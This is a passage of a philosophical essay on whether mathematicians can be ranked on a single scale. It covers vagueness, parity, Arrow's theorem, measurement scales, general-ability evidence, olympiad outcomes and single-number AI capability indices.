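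The suitcase example suggests one possible explanation. People are bad at detecting small differences, and they may mistake "I can't find a difference in overall quality" for "there isn't one". A committee can also be confident because its members have influenced one another, as Inglis and Aberdein found with judgements of beauty. I don't think the case of Aye and Bea is strong evidence against the ignorance view.

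The table raises a bigger problem for the view. We know all of A's and C's marks, because they are invented, so the only thing we could be ignorant of is how the marks combine. Everyone knows what the scales would measure with suitcases, but ranking A and C would require an exact rate at which solved problems trade against good explanations. That rate would have to be correct even though nobody knows it or can say how to find it. This is possible, but it's a lot to accept in order to keep the ranking complete.

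### Maybe "better mathematician" is vague

Broome thinks that many comparisons are vague in the way the word "bald" is. Counting a borderline man's hairs won't settle whether he is bald, because the word has no precise boundary. Similarly, Broome says it is indeterminate whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, because it is indeterminate how size, importance in the landscape and technological achievement weigh against each other. "A is a better mathematician than C" might likewise be neither true nor false.

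If so, we can't rely on the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz points out that it can be indeterminate both whether A and C are equally good and whether A+ is better than C, even though A+ is definitely better than A. The third premise is then neither true nor false. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) similarly objected that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

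Broome's view preserves part of the ranking. He uses sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. One sharpening of "bald" might be "having fewer than 10,000 hairs on one's head". A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If every sharpening of "better mathematician" ranks or ties every pair, then it is definitely true that A is better than C, or C is better than A, or they are equal, even though none of the three is definitely true by itself. On each sharpening, somebody is the best mathematician or tied for best, but there may be nobody who is definitely the best.

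Most philosophers would accept that "better mathematician" is somewhat vague. Broome made the stronger claim that vagueness explains all the hard comparisons, so there is never a pair for whom it is simply false that either is better and also false that they are equal. His original argument used what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that C is better than A, and not false that A is better than C, then A is better than C. He illustrated it with the suburbs of Canberra, which are named after great Australians. In his example, a new suburb must be named after the greatest Australian without one, and the candidates are Exe and Wye. You conclude that it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is. Broome says you should give Exe the suburb without hesitation, and that this could only be so obvious if Exe were greater.

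Let A improve at problem-solving again while C stays the same. Suppose that over some range of A's skill it is simply false that either is better. Above this range A is better, and it seems natural for the boundary to be blurred. But in the blurred region it would be false that C is better and not false that A is better, so by the collapsing principle A would already be better. The boundary would therefore have to be sharp, with a single problem making the difference. Broome finds this hard to believe, so he concludes that there is no such range and that the whole middle zone is vague.

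The principle has exceptions. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts one from the philosopher Luke Elson. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is borderline. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better. That could only be true if France were definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

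Broome calls Elson's property highly contrived and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, but he no longer relies on it. Elson's *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017) also defends the vagueness view without the principle.

A better argument for Broome's view comes from choices made one after another. His example is Sartre's student, who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, but the same puzzle arises in hiring. On Monday a department can hire A+ or C, and it chooses C. On Tuesday A+ has taken another job, but the department can still swap C for A, and it does. If C is neither better nor worse than either A or A+, and the department may choose freely in such cases, then both choices were fine. Yet the department ends up with A when it could have had A+, who is better at solving problems and no worse at anything else.

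On the vagueness view, the department definitely made a mistake. On every sharpening, either A+ is better than C and Monday's choice was wrong, or C is at least as good as A+, and therefore better than A, and Tuesday's choice was wrong. There may be no fact about which day the mistake happened. This seems to me an advantage of the view, although a department that changed its mind between Monday and Tuesday about what it needed might not have done anything wrong.

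Chang's main objection is that we may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but it would be odd to settle a comparison of creativity by picking at random how much each respect of creativity counts. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack has to sort him into "bald" or "not bald", Jack can flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says he wasn't, they do disagree, and each can offer reasons.

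Disagreements between mathematicians usually resemble Jack and Jill's second disagreement. When Gowers defended combinatorics against people who preferred theory, he gave reasons rather than proposing a new definition of "good mathematics". But Tao's list includes public relations, and whether that is part of being a good mathematician could easily be a matter of definition. Chang similarly thinks it may be vague whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity. So vagueness probably explains some of the difficulty of ranking mathematicians, even if Chang is right that it doesn't explain all of it.

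### Incomparable or on a par

Raz accepted the small-improvement argument and concluded that some options are incomparable. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, explains that on this account it is false that A is better than C, false that A is worse and false that they are equally good. More information or a more precise definition wouldn't make them comparable.

Dominance shows that such a relation is coherent. If "better" meant "dominates", A and C would be incomparable in this sense, with no ignorance or vagueness involved. Raz's defenders still need to explain why Ramanujan is comparable with the graduate student if he isn't comparable with Grothendieck. They can answer that a large enough difference in quality settles a comparison, even between people with different strengths, and that two people are incomparable only when they are closer in quality.

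Chang disagrees with this answer and uses what she calls the chaining argument to argue that A and C are comparable. Imagine a long list of mathematicians that starts with A, where each is very slightly worse than the one before in a single skill, and ends with Z, who can barely pass an undergraduate exam. C is plainly better than Z, so C and Z are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small change in one skill could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, C is also comparable with the mathematician just above Z, and with the next, and so on up to A.

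If A and C are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal, there must be some fourth way for them to compare. Chang calls it being on a par. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, and A and C could be on a par as mathematicians. She thinks philosophers have overlooked parity, just as someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and conclude that two equally good things must be incomparable.

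Derek Parfit had an earlier idea of this sort. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize. The novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but needn't be better than the novelist. Parfit thought that the first poet and the novelist could be roughly equal, and that they would still be only roughly equal even if we knew all the facts.

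The chaining argument may have the same flaw as the old puzzle about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. The mistake has something to do with the vagueness of "heap". Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument depends in the same way on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach this way is natural. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because two things either are comparable or they aren't, but she admits that this isn't decisive.

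I think Chang's argument has another problem. On her account, the mathematicians near Z are worse than C, and those near A are on a par with C. So unless the boundary between these groups is vague, one small improvement somewhere on the list must stop a mathematician from being worse than C. Either way, it isn't clear why the boundary between comparable and incomparable couldn't be sharp or vague too.

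Chang restricts the argument to cases where we can balance one respect against another. If dominance were the only rule, a small change could easily make two people comparable. Someone with marks of 10 and 9 is unranked against someone with 9 and 10, but if the second person's 9 becomes a 10, they dominate the first. So whether A and C could be on a par depends partly on whether a gain in exposition can ever make up for a loss in problem-solving. Our confidence about Ramanujan and the student suggests that at least some such trades are possible, since his originality more than makes up for his weaker technique.

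Chang thinks the difference between incomparability and parity affects what we can justify, even though both leave gaps in the ranking. In her view, we need some positive relation between two options to justify choosing one over the other, and parity is such a relation but incomparability isn't. But the economist Amartya Sen thought it was enough to choose something that isn't worse than any of the alternatives, which would allow a department to hire either A or C even if they were incomparable.

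The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Rabinowicz's account of parity, which is based on the preferences a reasonable person may have. On his account, one mathematician is better than another if every reasonable person must prefer her, and two are on a par if a reasonable person may prefer either. A department that prefers A and another that prefers C can then both be reasonable, even if they agree on every mark in the table, but neither could reasonably prefer Z.

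## Combining the dimensions into one score

G. H. Hardy is supposed to have rated mathematicians for pure talent on a scale from 0 to 100, giving himself 25, his collaborator J. E. Littlewood 30, David Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100. Paul Erdős passed the ratings on to Bruce Berndt, who published them in 1985, almost forty years after Hardy died, in the first volume of his edition of Ramanujan's notebooks. *And Free Lunch for All*, Kupershmidt's review of Berndt's volumes, quotes the passage. Ramanujan's biographer Robert Kanigel, quoted on Today in Science History's *Robert Kanigel Quotes* page, gives the same four numbers but calls the scale one of "natural mathematical ability", so the wording is second-hand at best.

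Hardy probably didn't mean his ratings to show who was the better mathematician overall. Rao, in *Life and work of the Mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan*, repeats the novelist C. P. Snow's report that Hardy put Ramanujan in the class of Euler and Gauss for natural genius, "though of course not in achievement". Rao also quotes Hardy as saying that when Ramanujan reached England, his formal mastery of continued fractions was beyond that of any mathematician in the world, but he had only a shadowy idea of what a proof was. Hardy was therefore ahead of Ramanujan on at least one dimension, proof, even though he rated himself 25.

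It is also unclear what arithmetic the numbers allow. If they show only order, Hardy could have used 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. If the gaps mean something, Hilbert's lead over Littlewood was ten times Littlewood's lead over Hardy. If the ratios mean something too, Ramanujan had four times Hardy's talent.

These readings correspond to three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale shows only who is ahead. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also lets us compare gaps. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, and the two gaps are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another in any unit. Hardy's anecdote has no unit or zero, and he was probably complimenting Ramanujan rather than measuring anything.

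### Adding up the marks

The invented marks for A, B and C show why the kind of scale matters. Here are their totals under three weightings.

| Weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dimension counts once | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Problem-solving and proof technique count double | 47 | 45 | 42 |
| Conjecture counts double | 33 | 41 | 40 |

Each of the three comes first under one of these weightings. Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on how finely we divide the work. If judgement were a sixth dimension instead of a part of conjecture, and each of the three got the same mark for it as for conjecture, equal weights would give A 33, B 41 and C 40, and B would overtake C.

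The overall order can also change when the weights and the rankings within each dimension stay the same. If we record C's theory-building as 7 instead of 9, C is still the best of the three at it, since A has 6 and B has 4, but C's total falls to 31 and B leads with 32. If we instead start from the original marks and raise A's problem-solving from 9 to 10 and A's conjecture from 3 to 6, A is still first in problem-solving and last in conjecture, but has the highest total, 34.

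People who disagree about weights disagree about what matters in mathematics. But if the marks show only order, replacing a 9 with a 7 doesn't change what anybody believes about C, so a total that depends on such a change is meaningless.

### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

Under some plausible conditions, no rule that uses only the order in each column can replace addition. This follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about how a society can combine its members' preferences. The theorem applies here if we treat each dimension as a voter. The problem-solving ballot is then A, B, C, and the exposition ballot is C, B, A.

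The rule must use only these orders and must produce a complete and transitive ranking, which may include ties. Arrow added four conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* applies them to words such as "healthy" and "athletic" that depend on several respects.

Unrestricted domain means that the rule has to work for every possible set of orderings. This is a reasonable requirement for ranking mathematicians, because people learn new skills and new people join the field. If the rule only had to handle likely combinations of skills, it might not work for a mathematician like Ramanujan.

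Weak Pareto is the condition that anyone ahead on every dimension must be ahead overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this is almost impossible to deny. It is also weaker than dominance, since it doesn't apply to people who tie on any dimension.

Non-dictatorship means that no single dimension always decides the overall ranking. If problem-solving always decided it, the slightest lead in problem-solving would outweigh any deficit in the other dimensions.

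Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the verdict on two mathematicians depends only on how those two compare on each dimension. One scoring rule that violates it gives everyone a point for each person they beat in a column and half a point for each person they tie with. Under this rule, A, B and C get 5 points each. If D joins the comparison with marks of 6, 7, 3, 5 and 4, A gets 9 points, B and C get 8, and D gets 5. Adding D, whom A dominates, has made A the best mathematician. That seems wrong, since nothing about A, B or C has changed.

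Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions if there are at least three people to rank. With two dimensions the proof is short. Suppose Pia got 8 in algebra and 6 in geometry, and Rosa got 5 and 9. A complete ranking must put one of them at least level with the other. Suppose that one is Pia. A third person, Quentin, got 4 in algebra and 7 in geometry. By independence, his marks can't affect how the rule ranks Pia against Rosa.

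Rosa beats Quentin in both exams, so by weak Pareto she ranks above him. Pia is at least level with Rosa, so Pia also ranks above Quentin, even though he beats her in geometry. Since only the order matters, Pia must rank above Quentin whenever she beats him in algebra, even if she wins by one mark and he is far ahead in geometry. The same steps with the names swapped give the same result for every other pair, so algebra is a dictator. If we had started by putting Rosa at least level with Pia, geometry would have been the dictator. With more dimensions the proof takes longer, but one of them is still a dictator.

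### Too many rules or none

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to a similar problem in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn had listed five criteria for a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that no unique algorithm combines them, because two scientists can agree on all five and reasonably weigh them differently. Okasha pointed out that if Arrow's conditions apply to theories, there is no acceptable algorithm at all, rather than too many as Kuhn thought.

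A committee ranking mathematicians can face either problem. If the marks can meaningfully be added, all three weightings in the table are coherent and the committee has to choose among them, which is Kuhn's problem. If the marks show only order, their totals are meaningless, and by Arrow's theorem no other way of combining them will meet all the conditions.

Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticised the analogy with voting, and Okasha later replied to them. One possible objection is that unrestricted domain is too strong a requirement. Voters can change their minds, but if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it will always be simpler, so a rule for choosing between those theories doesn't have to work for orders that can't occur. This objection is fairly good for two fixed theories but weaker for mathematicians, since a hiring committee sees different people every year. Restricting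 the domain doesn't always help either, because similar impossibility results hold under various weaker domain conditions, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden note.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options. Okasha observes that Kuhn's examples mostly had only two rival theories, and that many rules meet Arrow's conditions in such cases. So the theorem doesn't rule out comparing one machine with one mathematician, though it does make it harder to identify the best mathematician for the machine to beat.

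### Giving up one of the conditions

Some people might let one dimension decide. Okasha considers a strict empiricist who always prefers the theory that fits the data better and uses simplicity only to break ties. Someone who values theorems above all else could likewise rank mathematicians by problem-solving and consider the other dimensions only when two people tie.

Okasha's two objections to the empiricist also apply to ranking mathematicians. First, the tie-breakers need an order of their own, and it isn't obvious whether conjecture should come before theory-building. Second, a theory that fits the data perfectly may be fitting noise. Similarly, a small lead in problem-solving may be luck, for example because one person happened to have read the right paper. A rule that lets such a lead outweigh everything else would often pick the wrong person.

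Another option is to stop requiring a complete ranking. Dominance then satisfies all the other conditions. In fact it has no competitors if we also treat every dimension alike and insist that whoever dominates another is better. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof of this by John Weymark from 1984. This helps explain why dominance left so many pairs unranked. Without information beyond the order in each column, we can only rank more pairs by treating some dimensions differently from others or breaking one of Arrow's conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden see no reason to treat dimensions alike, because we owe fairness to voters and not to respects of comparison. They also doubt that ordinary comparisons leave as many gaps as dominance does. (Giving up transitivity instead would let a majority of the columns decide, at the risk of a cycle.)

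### Using more than the order

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it is better to reject the assumption that the columns show only order. Okasha also thinks this is the most attractive escape, and credits it to Amartya Sen, who noticed how little information Arrow's rules can use. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* similarly argues that whether there is a good way to combine the dimensions of people's welfare depends on how precisely we can measure each one and whether we can compare them with one another.

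Adding the marks assumes, for example, that A's four-mark lead over C in problem-solving is the same size as C's four-mark lead over A in exposition. An interval scale for each column isn't enough to justify this, because doubling the numbers in the conjecture column would only change the unit, yet it would move B from second place to first.

If the columns share a unit, weighted sums meet all of Arrow's other conditions. This avoids Arrow's problem, but infinitely many weightings remain, so we still face Kuhn's problem of choosing one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively conclude that such comparisons are often vague, because the meaning of the word doesn't pick out one weighting.

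If each column is a ratio scale, meaning that it has a true zero, we can multiply the marks instead of adding them, which gives A 5,184, B 9,072 and C 10,080. Doubling every mark for conjecture then doubles all three products and doesn't change their order, so the columns don't need a common unit. Weights can still change the order, but we now apply them as powers. If we square the marks for conjecture before multiplying, B leads C by 81,648 to 70,560.

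Products reward all-round ability more than sums do. Suppose three people have marks of 10 and 1, 1 and 10, and 5 and 5 on two dimensions. Neither specialist beats the all-rounder on both dimensions, but no weighted sum puts her first, because one of the specialists always has a weighted average of at least 5.5. Multiplying the marks does put her first, with 25 against 10 for each specialist. Whether this is a good thing depends on what we want from mathematicians. A product also gives a total of zero to anyone with a zero on any dimension, which would be harsh on a brilliant solver who never explained anything.

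Multiplying marks also requires the right zero on each scale. If we subtract three from everybody's mark for proof technique, the products become 3,240 for A, 4,536 for B and 2,520 for C, so C drops from first to last. The number of problems someone has solved has an obvious zero, but the meaning of zero skill at theory-building is much less clear. An explanation might even deserve a negative mark if it leaves readers more confused. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof by Kai-yuen Tsui and Weymark that allowing negative values brings back the impossibility for ratio scales.

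We can count solved problems, but we may only be able to rank explanations. Adding a count to a ranking is no easier than adding two rankings. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel use a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya to show that plausible conditions for combining different types of scale contradict one another. So a precise measure of problem-solving may not help much if the other dimensions don't have one.

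A more modest proposal is to use the same words to grade every dimension, which *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests for scientific theories. A committee could grade each mathematician as outstanding, good, adequate or poor in each column. These grades don't measure how much better one level is than another, but "good" in one column ranks above "adequate" in another. This is enough for some rules, such as comparing people by their middle grade. If we treat the marks in the table as shared grades, C's middle mark is 7 and the others' is 6, so C comes first. Changing every 6 in the table to 6.9 would put B ahead on the total, by 33.8 to 33, but C would still have the best middle mark.

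This avoids Arrow's result, but the middle grade doesn't reflect how good someone's best work is. A's problem-solving could improve from excellent to the best in history without changing A's rank. The committee would also have to agree on what counts as "good" exposition, and Inglis and Aberdein's participants disagreed about the appeal of one short proof.

### When a score can represent a ranking

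If a committee has a complete and transitive ranking of a finite number of mathematicians, it can turn the ranking into a score by giving each person the number of people they are at least as good as. A ranking that lacks either property can't be written as a score, because any score produces a ranking that has both.

When there are infinitely many possible profiles, a ranking of them can't always be expressed as a single score. Suppose marks can be any real number from 0 to 1, and we rank people by problem-solving, with exposition as a tie-breaker. At every level of problem-solving, someone with 1 for exposition ranks above someone with 0, so there must be a gap between their combined scores. Each gap contains a fraction. Gaps for different levels can't overlap, because everyone at a higher level outranks everyone at a lower one, so each level needs its own fraction. But there are more real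 numbers from 0 to 1 than there are fractions, so no single score can match this ranking.

The economist Gérard Debreu studied the missing condition in 1954. A complete and transitive ranking has a score exactly when we can choose a countable set of profiles (one we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on) such that, whenever one profile is better than another, a member of the set lies between them or ties with one of them. Whole-number marks always meet this condition. For the marks in the table, we can rank by problem-solving and break ties from left to right by writing the digits side by side, which gives scores of 98,364 for A, 76,946 for B and 54,798 for C.

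No single score can capture a partial order with unranked pairs, but a set of scores can. For each mathematician Z, give everyone a 1 if they are at least as good as Z and a 0 if they aren't. Then A is at least as good as B exactly when A does at least as well as B on all these scores. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity gives A a 1 wherever B has one. Conversely, suppose A does at least as well as B on every score. B gets a 1 on the score for Z = B, so A does too, which means A is at least as good as B.

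A set of weightings can do the same job. Dominance is an extreme case, because one mathematician dominates another exactly when every weighting that gives each dimension a positive weight puts her ahead. A committee could use a narrower set. Suppose its members can't agree on exact weights but do agree to keep each one between one and two and to treat the marks as having a common unit. D is one mark ahead of B in both technique and theory-building, but B leads by one in problem-solving, six in conjecture and two in exposition. Even the weights that favour D most put B five points ahead of D, and C four points ahead. A, B and C are still unranked, since all the weightings in the table of totals fall within the range.

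People talk about real mathematicians in much the same way. They confidently rank Ramanujan above a diligent graduate student but hesitate to rank him against Grothendieck. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, like Broome, would say that it is vague whether A or C is better, not that the two are incomparable. The committee can use the same weightings on either view.

### Rarity as a common unit

If a natural unit applied to every dimension, we could combine them without having to invent one. One candidate is rarity. We could measure someone's skill at exposition by how few people are as good, and treat a one-in-a-million expositor as equal to a one-in-a-million problem-solver.

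In 2026 someone used this idea to convert AI results in mathematics contests into IQs. Test designers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Of the roughly 4.1 million Americans born in a typical year, about six reach the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That is about one in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. An American gets a perfect score about once every two years, which corresponds to an IQ of 177. By this conversion, an AI system with a perfect score would have a mathematical IQ of at least 177.

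This calculation shows that very few people have done what the system did, and it puts contests of different difficulty on one scale. But the figure depends on the rules, which allow six team members. If they allowed twelve, the figure would fall to about 168 without any change in what the pupils could do. Most children also never train for the olympiad, so the calculation measures how many people reach the team, not how many could.

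Using rarity to combine dimensions is harder. Suppose one mathematician is one in a million at solving problems and one in ten at explaining them, while another is one in a thousand at both. In IQ points, the specialist totals 290 (171 plus 119) and the all-rounder 292 (146 twice). If we instead give a point for each factor of ten in rarity, the specialist gets seven points and the all-rounder six. The two methods use the same rarities but rank the mathematicians differently. The bell curve is a convention for turning places in an order into numbers, so it doesn't measure how much more skill the rarer person has.

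Rarity, like the points for beating people in each column, also depends on what other people can do. If schools taught everyone to write clearly, good expositors would become less rare, and their marks would fall even though their explanations were just as good. And some rare skills don't matter. Reciting more digits of π than anyone else doesn't make someone a great mathematician.

The rarity scale ends at the best human, and for machines the range beyond that is the most interesting part. The best of eight billion people is one in eight billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. If two machines can both do what no human can, counting humans can't rank them, even if one is far better than the other. So we might use rarity to tell when a machine has reached the top of the human range in a particular contest, but not how far beyond it the machine has gone.

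### Scores for a purpose

Mathematicians can still be scored coherently. The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Its rules count a point for geometry the same as a point for number theory, without anyone having to prove that the two reflect equal skill, and the totals determine who wins.

A university department can similarly set its weights by asking how much problem-solving ability it would give up for a better teacher. If it badly needs good explainers, it might count exposition double, which gives A 34, B 38 and C 41. An institute that wants to settle one famous conjecture might instead double problem-solving and technique, and hire A. These decisions don't contradict each other, because the department and the institute have different needs. A prize committee can choose weights that suit its prize, though two members who agree on the prize's purpose may still disagree about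 the exact weights.

We still lack a score that doesn't depend on any purpose. Averaging over all the purposes people have wouldn't solve this, because we would have to decide how much each purpose counts, which is the original problem. A purpose-free score would matter less if all sensible weightings gave nearly the same ranking, as they might if one underlying ability explained most of the differences between mathematicians.

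Hardy's scale may have suited his purpose, if he wanted to say whose gifts amazed him most. But Rao quotes Hardy as saying that Ramanujan arrived in Cambridge in 1914 without having heard of Cauchy's theorem, a basic result about functions of a complex variable. A college looking for a lecturer on that subject would have needed a scale that ranked Hardy above Ramanujan.

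## The case for one underlying ability

The choice of weights matters less if people who are good at one kind of mathematics are usually good at the others. This is the strongest argument for a single ordering. Its defenders only have to show that the skills are correlated strongly enough. They don't have to show that problem-solving and exposition are the same skill, or find the correct weights for them.

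In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains why. Krakauer (2026) summarises the later evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In a typical set of tests, a single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, the usual measure of how much people differ. General factors from different sets of tests also correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters. If mathematics worked the same way, a committee's choice of weighting would make little difference.

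These studies mostly gave general mental tests to ordinary people. They didn't measure how well research mathematicians frame conjectures or build theories, and no standard test of either skill exists. The evidence about leading mathematicians is therefore indirect.

A common factor can also exist without a single ability behind it. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical pattern from g as the cause of the pattern. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that correlations arise easily when tests draw on overlapping skills. Suppose solving problems and explaining each depend on four small skills, two of which they share, and all the skills are unrelated to each other. If the skills vary equally and count equally, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, although no general ability exists. On another theory, skills become correlated because they help each other grow, as when someone learns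 a technique by explaining it to students.

### How many pairs correlation can rank

Suppose each mathematician's score on each of the five dimensions is the sum of a general part, shared by all five, and a part specific to that dimension. The parts are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Any two dimensions then have a correlation of 0.5, and a single weighted sum of the five scores accounts for 60 per cent of their variance, which is at the top of the range for mental tests.

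If Ann and Ben are two such mathematicians, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/3. Ann is ahead on a dimension when her lead in its special part is bigger than Ben's lead in the general part. (A lead can be negative.) So Ann dominates Ben when his general lead is smaller than all five of her special leads, and Ben dominates Ann when it is larger than all five. These six leads are independent and have the same distribution, so Ben's general lead has a 1/6 chance of being the smallest and a 1/6 chance of being the largest. With d dimensions, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(d + 1).

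At this correlation, one third of pairs can be ranked, compared with 1/16 if the skills were independent. Even if the correlation were 0.8, about 42 per cent of pairs would be unranked.

A defender of a single ordering can reply that dominance is too strict, because a tiny deficit in one skill prevents it. In the same model, whoever has the larger general part is ahead on any given skill three times out of four. If the marks also share a unit, we can compare the three weightings that each put a different one of A, B and C first. The committee would get the same answer from all three for about 92 per cent of random pairs, compared with 81 per cent if the skills were independent.

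I think this is a good reply for pairs picked at random, but leading mathematicians aren't picked at random.

### Selection at the top

Universities and prize committees choose people partly for the skills we want to compare, which changes how those skills correlate. Suppose marks for problem-solving and another skill each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If a department keeps only the top tenth at problem-solving, the correlation among those people is about 0.23. They are all good solvers, so the small differences between them are less useful for predicting their other skills.

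If the department instead keeps the top tenth by the total of both marks, the correlation becomes about −0.33. Anyone who gets in with weak exposition must be a very good problem-solver, and vice versa. The members could easily conclude that being good at one makes you worse at the other, even though the two skills go together in the wider population.

Contrasts between famous mathematicians are weak evidence against a common factor. Ramanujan and Grothendieck both became famous for being extraordinary at something, so the contrast between them doesn't show that their skills are unrelated in general. Dyson's division of mathematicians into birds and frogs may partly reflect the same selection effect, because someone poor at both kinds of work would probably not have become his colleague.

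But a single ranking is less useful among people selected for high ability, who are the ones newspapers want to rank. In the model with five dimensions, switching from equal weights to double weight on problem-solving and technique reverses the order of about 4.5 per cent of random pairs. Among the top one per cent by equal-weight total, it reverses roughly 17 per cent of pairs. The people at the top have similar totals, so a modest change in the weights is more likely to reverse their order.

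### What olympiad scores predict

A score can still be useful within a selected group. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. National teams had already selected them for solving problems, but their scores still varied widely, averaging 16 points out of 42 with a standard deviation of 11.

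The researchers matched the contestants to records of doctorates, publications and citations, and allowed for differences between countries and competition years. Each extra point went with a 2.6 per cent increase in mathematics publications and a 4.3 per cent increase in citations (a slightly different analysis in the same paper implies about 4.5 per cent). At that rate, someone who scored 11 points more would have about a third more publications. Each extra point also went with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

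The difference was even larger for the most famous achievements. Gold medallists who later earned a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. That ratio depends on very few people, since about 0.2 per cent of the contestants won a Fields Medal, but it is hard to dismiss as luck.

This is probably the best evidence that a single score can be informative about mathematicians. Results in a two-day, six-problem contest predict research decades later, even though research problems can take years and may have no solution. Agarwal and Gaule had good reasons to expect a weaker link, and they note that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses.

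But the study doesn't show that high scorers are better on all five dimensions. Only about 22 per cent of the contestants got a doctorate in mathematics, so high scorers may publish more partly because they are more likely to become mathematicians. A high score might also bring opportunities, in which case it would affect someone's career as well as predict it. And if Bessis is right that the profession rewards hard theorems and undervalues explanation, then citations and prizes partly measure problem-solving, as the contests do. None of the outcomes directly measures whether someone writes clearly or invents good definitions.

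Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. In the researchers' analysis, a difference of 12 olympiad points is associated with a gap of about the same size. Many of these people would therefore rank very differently by score than by publications. Ranking by score might be fairer to their talent as teenagers, but it couldn't show which of them later did better mathematics.

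Most prize-winning mathematicians also don't come from this group. In later work, Agarwal and Gaule found that science olympiad medallists account for 13 per cent of the winners of major mathematics prizes, a large share for such a small group. Some of the other 87 per cent may never have had the chance to compete, since the United States joined the mathematical olympiad only in 1974 and China in 1985.

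### One number for each AI model

Researchers can test the idea of a common factor more directly on AI models, because they can run dozens of tests on each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method as the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index.

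The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. If capability is one unit higher than difficulty, the predicted score is about 73 per cent with a slope of 1 and about 88 per cent with a slope of 2. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were given different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

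One number per model fits surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that a single number can't really capture capability, and they chose this method because it was simple. The index also has the same problem as equal weights for A, B and C, because splitting one benchmark into two similar ones makes its questions count about twice as much.

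Other studies measure how much of the variation in scores a single factor or weighted sum explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79 per cent for 96 model versions on twelve benchmarks. These figures are mostly higher than those for people. But the number of factors depends on the data, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds support for five or six.

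Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so the tests will appear to measure the same thing. Hiring only excellent people has the opposite effect, making skills within a department look less related than they are in people generally. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Krakauer found that the share of variation captured by a single weighted sum fell from 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among four later ones, though four models are far too few to establish a trend.

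Zhu also tested whether one factor was enough to predict a score left out of the analysis. A standard rule for counting factors had kept only one. But with the methods that predicted best, three factors did slightly better than one, so the single number had lost some useful information. With some other methods, one factor did better than three.

### What the number misses within mathematics

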